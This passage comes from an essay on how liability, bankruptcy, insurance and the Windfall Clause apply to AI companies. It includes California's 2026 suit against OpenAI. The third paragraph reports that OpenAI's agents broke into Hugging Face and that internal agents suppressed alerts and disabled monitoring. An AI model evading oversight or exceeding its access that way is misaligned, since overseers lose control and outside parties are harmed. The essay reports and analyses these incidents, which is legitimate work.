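Being a PBC does not add to a company's legal liability. Delaware's statute gives outsiders no right to enforce the balancing duty, and it does not require a PBC to buy insurance or set money aside for victims. A PBC's stockholders have the same limited liability as those of an ordinary corporation. Victims have to sue under ordinary law and collect from whatever the company owns.

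If the company goes bankrupt, victims also have to share with its other creditors. Lenders with collateral generally come first, and most of the others divide what is left in proportion to what the company owes them. In the invented example, a firm with $500 billion faces $2 trillion in claims from victims, who would get 25 cents on the dollar. If suppliers claimed another $500 billion for broken contracts, everyone would get 20 cents, and the victims' total would fall from $500 billion to $400 billion. Anthropic has about $900 billion in contractual commitments, so such claims could be large. But suppliers could seek only their actual losses, not the full price of every contract.

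Governments can act before anyone reaches that point. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about it. He calls this a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the safety or rights of the whole community. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. It cites the BBC in calling the case apparently the first that a US state has brought over the incident.

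*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the attack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable". He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Its reply has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar accidents. But part of Bonta's case concerns what OpenAI told the public about its safety, and other companies' accidents are not a rebuttal to that part. No court has ruled on the claims.

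California could bring both claims against an ordinary corporation, because neither depends on OpenAI's public benefit status or its balancing duty. The business judgment rule is no defense when a state accuses a company of endangering the public, because the rule protects directors from claims that they managed the company badly. OpenAI could therefore lose the case even if its directors had balanced every interest carefully.

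The remedies Bonta wants would do more to deter than to compensate. He has asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose civil penalties and make the company surrender profits from the practices he calls risky. California's Unfair Competition Law sets penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations, and the money goes to the government. Having to surrender profits could change a company's decisions more. In the invented example, the firm releases the model because it expects to keep the $10 billion. If it expected a court to take that money, it would have no financial reason to go ahead.

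Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous advice. Those cases concern harm that has allegedly happened, while Bonta's nuisance claim also covers danger to critical infrastructure that no agent has yet damaged.

### Liability, insurance and the Windfall Clause

Legislators or companies could add stronger arrangements to any corporate form. Three of the best-known proposals do quite different things.

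| | Lowers the risk | Shares the profits | Compensates victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Yes, but weakly once the harm exceeds what the firm can pay | No | Up to what the firm can pay |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if insurers price the risk well | No | Up to the policy's limit |
| Windfall Clause | No | Yes, if profits are enormous | No |

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove that the company should have run another safety test, which is difficult when experts disagree about what is safe enough. The main objection is that a company still cannot pay more than it has. In the first section's calculation, the firm gains from the release even though it pays out everything it owns after a disaster. Weil proposes to address this by letting courts add punitive damages in smaller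 accidents, when the company still has the money, to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened.

Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay for the risk in advance. An insurer that covered the full $2 trillion would need a premium of at least $20 billion for a 1% chance of disaster, so the firm would not release a model that earned only $10 billion. If six months of testing halved that chance, the premium would fall by $10 billion, so the firm would accept a delay that cost it $4 billion. Unlike the balancing duty, the insurance would work even if the directors cared only about profit.

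However, nobody could sell such a policy. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion in capital between them, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. A smaller policy would guarantee payment after smaller accidents but leave most of a catastrophe uncovered. Friedman proposes requiring the other leading AI developers to pay what the responsible one could not, which would also give them a strong reason to monitor one another's safety.

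Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. A company that adopts it promises to give away part of any profits that are extremely large compared with the world economy. For example, a company might promise half of its yearly profits above 1% of the world's output, which is about $1.2 trillion. If it made $2 trillion in profit in a year, it would give away $400 billion. No company's yearly profit has ever come close to the $1.2 trillion threshold, so the promise costs almost nothing to make today.

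A company might also escape the promise before it had to pay. OpenAI's profit cap was in effect a windfall clause, and OpenAI removed it before the business had any profits to share. A government could make the obligation much harder to escape by turning it into a tax on extreme profits. A tax would also give that country's voters, including those at risk from AI, some say in how the money is spent.
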